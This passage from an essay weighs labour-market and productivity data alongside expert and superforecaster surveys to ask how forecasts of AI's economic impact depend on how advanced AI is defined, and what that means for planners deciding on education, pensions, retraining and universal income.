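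None of this includes the value of the work AI does. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Output per hour has been growing faster than in the 2010s. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a research organization in Washington, puts the rate at about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022. In an essay published in August, EIG (2026) argues that AI probably didn't start this acceleration, since companies were still spending little on AI when it began. AI may be contributing to it now.

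An economy can also produce more per hour by working its staff and machines harder. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a San Francisco Fed measure designed to remove this effect. That measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5 percent. The contrast is a little misleading, because the measure also leaves out gains from giving workers more equipment. But if AI were already making the whole economy much more efficient, we would expect the measure to have grown by more than 0.07 percent.

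Erik Brynjolfsson, who worked on the payroll study, is more optimistic. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that the productivity gains started to arrive in 2025. Brynjolfsson expects productivity to follow a J-shaped curve after an important invention. Firms first spend time on training and reorganization, which official statistics mostly don't count as output, and they see the benefits later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Nick Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the recent improvement mostly predates generative AI and that AI's own effect still appears small, though they expect large and lasting gains eventually. A J-curve would reconcile the two views, but early data can't distinguish delayed gains from no gains.

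### What these figures can decide

If further research confirms that AI caused even half of the employment gap for young workers, the data would show that AI can change who gets hired before it becomes strong AI and matches people at everything. This would support the automation view, but only for effects of about that size. An 11 percent fall in one age group's employment in some occupations could be the start of a much larger change. It could also be most of what happens, if firms create enough new work for beginners or find that they need to train people to replace their senior staff.

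Data can also test forecasts that come with a number and a date. The spike in graduate unemployment that Fink feared in 2026 didn't happen. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Nothing close to that has happened yet, but the five years run until 2030.

Small effects in 2026 do little to distinguish slow adoption from a sharp change later, because AI 2027, like Narayanan and Kapoor, predicted little visible change before 2029. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slow-adoption view gave a 95 percent chance of stable total employment in 2026 and the sharp-change view gave 90 percent. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now be about 51 percent confident in slow adoption. Widespread job losses would have been much more informative, since neither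 camp expected them this soon.

Total employment is less informative than whether firms are dismissing experienced workers as well as hiring fewer beginners, and whether firms that use AI are diverging from similar firms that don't. Both changes are likely if AI's effects on work are spreading. The Stanford economists now publish their payroll results every month, so a planner could notice a rise in dismissals fairly quickly, but still too late for some decisions. Students who start a four-year accounting degree in 2027, for example, will look for work in 2031, and the planner has to choose how many places to offer before any of these figures are much help in predicting the job market that year.

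## How forecasts change with the definition of advanced AI

Planners have to rely on forecasts until better data are available. AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will match people at everything depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading AI venues. Grace and colleagues asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when people could build machines that carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both, they told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore any advantage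 that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury.

| Milestone | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task in accounting better than accountants, it is hard to see what they would still need to learn over the following 69 years to do the whole job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) found a similar gap. Its 2016 survey of 352 researchers gave a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2138, 77 years after the matching date for high-level machine intelligence.

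Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Before giving a date for full automation, researchers had to forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then name an occupation likely to be among the last. Thinking of a very hard job first probably leads people to give a later date. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more than "task" does. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

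Some researchers may also have forecast adoption despite the instructions. The question is easy to misread, and Sarma and colleagues describe its full automation milestone as requiring "economic deployment", which it explicitly excluded. Since the researchers were not asked when machines will actually hold all the jobs, 2116 is a poor forecast of when that will happen.

Even the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence depends on how the question is asked. Half the researchers named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of it, and their answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years. The other half estimated its chance within set numbers of years, which moved the 50 percent point to 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight.

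The wording of a survey question could nearly halve the planner's forecast. The date of 2047 implies a chance of almost 0.5 that strong AI is feasible by 2045, while the forecast for full automation implies perhaps 0.2. With the invented figures used earlier for industrial-scale change, the planner's forecast would be about 0.45 in the first case and 0.24 in the second.

### What has happened to the dates since

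The 2047 date was already 13 years earlier than the one from a similar survey in 2022, and it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but Claude and a mathematician proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, after three. They expected a machine to be able to wire a new house ten years before AI solved such a problem, but electricians still wire houses. When they named occupations likely to be among the last automated, the most common category was computing and mathematics.

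The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers and economists every month. It also surveys superforecasters, who have an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

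The "if" matters because treating the experts' medians as one person's view gives only about a 31 percent chance of AGI by 2045, and the chance doesn't reach one half until about 2057. The definition matters too. This AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, and it may cost up to five times as much as a person. It would not have to do physical tasks such as lifting a patient, and if it cost five times as much as an accountant, it would replace few accountants. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, similarly used a definition that covered just over 90 percent of economically relevant tasks. The tasks that such definitions leave out could be the ones that hold the economy back.

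There is some evidence that forecasters still underestimate AI progress. The panel's experts expected that by the end of 2026, the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent reliability. A model from Anthropic reached 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who also underestimated progress, suggests that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

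This is a good reason to raise p somewhat. It is a weaker reason to trust company leaders' forecasts for 2045, because an 18-month record tests only short forecasts, and Todd scored predictions about AI, not about the economy. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. That is compatible with the older survey, in which researchers in 2023 gave machines a 10 percent chance of doing every task by 2027, because "may" can cover a very wide range of probabilities.

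### What people expect if AI advances quickly

To show whether strong AI is a crux, forecasters have to say what they expect with and without it, because dates alone aren't enough. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues come closest to measuring this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public to forecast the American economy under three scenarios for AI in 2030.

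- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and in some homes a robot can unload the dishwasher.
- In the moderate scenario, AI can do nearly all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and clerical worker, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

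An ability counts only if AI can match human cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it. The rapid scenario is therefore fairly close to strong AI, although it requires AI to do "most" tasks rather than virtually all of them. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance on average, AI experts 16 percent and superforecasters 13 percent.

These are the median forecasts for around 2050. Labor force participation, the share of adults who work or are looking for work, was about 62 percent in early 2026. The richest tenth of households held 71 percent of wealth in 2023.

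| Outcome | Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth | Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| | AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| | Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Labor force participation | Economists | 59% | 57% | 55% |
| | AI experts | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| | Superforecasters | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth | Economists | 73% | 75% | 80% |
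| | AI experts | 74% | 77% | 80% |
| | Superforecasters | 72% | 75% | 75% |

All three groups expect faster AI progress to bring more growth and less work, but the changes they forecast are modest considering that the machines would surpass people at most things. The study's summary, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), notes that the United States last had a decade of growth above 3.5 percent between 1992 and 2001. Labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, and the richest tenth last held 80 percent of wealth in 1939.

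Economists attributed their modest growth forecasts mostly to slow adoption, but also to aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. By 2050, though, firms in the rapid scenario would have had twenty years to adopt the technology. Economists who still forecast 3.5 percent growth then must expect adoption to take about as long as it did with electricity, or expect the few tasks still done by humans to slow the rest of the economy.

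They expect unemployment to stay at 6 percent in the rapid scenario, compared with 5 percent in the slow one, because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. Karger and colleagues estimate from the participation forecasts that rapid progress would mean about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. AI experts expect 8 percent unemployment.

### How large the gap is

The economists forecast that growth in 2050 will be 1.5 percentage points a year higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Over the whole period, the faster growth would make the economy about 40 percent larger. That difference should matter a great deal to a finance ministry, but it is far smaller than an industrial revolution compressed into a few years.

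The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about that possibility more directly in a later wave. According to *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert gives a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies will be growing by at least 10 percent a year in 2050 if progress is rapid. In the earlier invented example, the chance of industrial-scale change with strong AI was 0.8. If we measure such change by 10 percent growth, the median expert's figure is 0.1, so rapid progress can raise that chance by at most 0.1. For this expert, capability is not much of a crux for explosive growth, because such growth is unlikely either way.

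Whether strong AI is feasible makes a large difference to the forecasts of a sizable minority. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, a quarter of AI experts gave a best guess of 10 percent or more for economic growth in the rapid scenario. AI experts expect more growth from moderate progress than economists expect from rapid progress, so the two groups would still disagree even if they knew exactly how good AI will be in 2030.

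Karger and colleagues confirmed this by splitting up the variance in economists' forecasts, a measure of how much the forecasts differ. Learning whether the rapid scenario had come true would remove only about 5 percent of the variance for growth in 2050, 4 percent for participation and 2 percent for wealth inequality. These shares are small partly because economists think the scenario unlikely, but a rough calculation from the study's figures for growth in 2030 suggests that the share would stay below 10 percent even if the scenario had a 50 percent chance. These economists seem to disagree about the economics and not about the AI, the opposite of what the economist Tom Cunningham had argued about forecasters in 2025.

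These results are not conclusive. The scenarios describe AI in 2030, so someone forecasting 2050 under slow progress may still expect strong AI in 2040, which narrows the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts. Two economists who accept the same rapid scenario may also disagree about how much AI will advance over the following twenty years, and the calculation counts that as a disagreement about economics. The forecasts for 2030 cover average growth from 2025 to 2029, mostly before the AI described in the rapid scenario would exist.

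Karger and colleagues also concede that the survey displayed past growth figures prominently, which may have anchored respondents to them. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. A separate group of economists on the Institute's panel answered a shorter version in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of rapid progress was 20 percent, double that of the economists in the main study, yet their forecasts for growth and participation were about the same. This fits the finding that forecasts of AI progress are only weakly related to forecasts of the economy.

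The panel also rated AI's importance on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. Their AGI forecasts imply about a 21 percent chance that AGI will exist by then. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one is an average and the other comes from medians, but some experts seem to expect a change on that scale without AGI. They also evidently don't think such a change would have to involve explosive growth.

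### Health, crime and catastrophe

The gap is wider for some outcomes other than growth and jobs. These are the median experts' forecasts from the summer of 2026, the last two from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026):

| Outcome | Recent figure | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
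| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills over 10 percent of people, by 2050 | | 1% | 5% |

Cybercrime losses would more than double even if progress is slow, so a bank has reason to improve its defenses whether or not it thinks strong AI is feasible. Life expectancy depends much more on how capable AI becomes, and well over half of the expected gain comes only if progress is rapid. But many of the forecasters doubted that new treatments would do much about the three diseases in the near term, since poverty and weak health systems cause many of the deaths.

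For catastrophe, the gap is only 4 percentage points, smaller than the gap for job displacement in the invented example. But a question can be a crux for a decision without being a crux for a forecast. A catastrophe of that size would kill at least 800 million people, so a 4-point difference in its probability means at least 32 million expected deaths. Governments should therefore care much more about this small gap than about a large gap in something like programmers' pay.

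Most groups expected the world's average life satisfaction to rise only slightly, from 5.44 out of 10 in 2025 to about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. This is a reasonable guess because financial crises and a pandemic have barely moved the average, although none of those events threatened to replace most of the world's workers.

### A warning that doesn't mention AGI

On July 13, 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a statement called "We Must Act Now". It says that AI may become "radically more powerful" over the next ten years. It warns that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in much less time. The change could displace workers on a large scale, but it could also raise living standards, according to the statement, which asks economists, governments and technology companies to start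 building institutions that will steer AI toward complementing people.

The statement doesn't mention AGI or define "radically more powerful", so people who disagree about either could sign it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) lists the organizers as Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years, also signed, and spoke of the need to "redirect AI" to benefit workers.

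This statement is about what AI *could* do, so it doesn't contradict the economists' 3.5 percent forecast. Someone who gave such a transformation a 5 percent chance could honestly sign it. It shows that many leading economists consider the possibility too serious to ignore, but not how likely they think it is or whether they think it requires strong AI. Cunningham said that economists are uncertain about what is coming.

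*‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) collects some economists' reservations about the wider debate. Nela Richardson, chief economist of the payroll company ADP, has said that much of the discussion of AI and jobs is "guesswork". Acemoglu had earlier called much of the talk about productivity "brainless", though recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption.

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of how exposed each job is to AI, some based on what AI could do and others on what people use it for. The measures based on what AI could do showed higher exposure, and all five differed most for the jobs that seem most threatened, such as telemarketers, writers and tax preparers. This makes it harder to plan accounting courses, because how threatened tax work looks depends partly on which measure the planner picks.

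### Plans for more than one future

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures and stop asking when AGI will arrive. Defense planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its odds. They pick scenarios that are plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues suggest treating AI the same way and deciding in advance which events should trigger a change of plan. They also want forecasters to say how a policy would change the outcome, because a 20 percent probability alone gives an official little idea of what to do.

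Of the six policies Karger and colleagues asked economists about, the most popular, with 72 percent in support, was giving displaced workers up to $25,000 a year for retraining. The economists expected it to raise labor force participation in 2030 by half a percentage point on their ordinary view of the future, and by a full point if AI progress is rapid. These forecasts suggest that retraining is worthwhile in either case. But some of the economists doubted that it could keep up with fast automation, and with strong AI it might achieve very little.

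The planner's nursing colleges look like another safe choice. Economists expect employment of health professionals and personal care workers to grow by 2030, and their ranking of occupations did not change significantly when they assumed rapid AI progress. By 2050, they expect care and service work to make up 53 percent of the labor force in their ordinary forecast and 57 percent if progress is rapid. They expect the share of skilled trades and industrial work to fall to 11 percent in the ordinary forecast and 8 percent in the rapid scenario. The rapid scenario includes capable robots, so training places for electricians are a riskier investment than places for nurses.

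The effect on pensions is less straightforward. Total pay, the base for payroll contributions, would be roughly a fifth higher in 2050 if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Economists expect workers to receive a smaller share of all income in the rapid case, 45 percent instead of 52 percent, but the economy would be about 40 percent larger. The extra ten years of life expectancy might strain a contribution-funded scheme more than the smaller share would. Contributions would run out only if labor's share fell toward zero, as it does in some growth models with full automation, and almost none of the economists' forecasts are that low.

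The case for a universal income depends much more on strong AI. Economists expect the median household to earn about $100,000 in 2050 if progress is rapid and $92,000 if it is slow. Under these forecasts, most families wouldn't need to replace their wages. The economists also expected a payment of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15 percent sales tax, to lower labor force participation by two percentage points. Of the economists, 37 percent supported the payment, compared with 48 percent of the public. The case for it becomes far stronger if wages collapse. A legislature could draft the law now and have it take effect only if labor's share of income fell below an agreed level.

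Other preparations would take too long to wait for a trigger like that. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that people will get the benefits of AI only if they keep meaningful control over their lives, and if rival powers keep the world stable enough to make that possible. Countries would need years to negotiate such an arrangement. The leaders of some AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues accept that if those leaders are right, much of this preparation may come too late.

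The planner would be sensible to make the decision about the accounting course easier to change, and could do so by replacing the four-year degree with two years of general business followed by two years of specialization. Students who start in 2027 would then decide in 2029 whether to specialize in accounting, with two more years of payroll data available.
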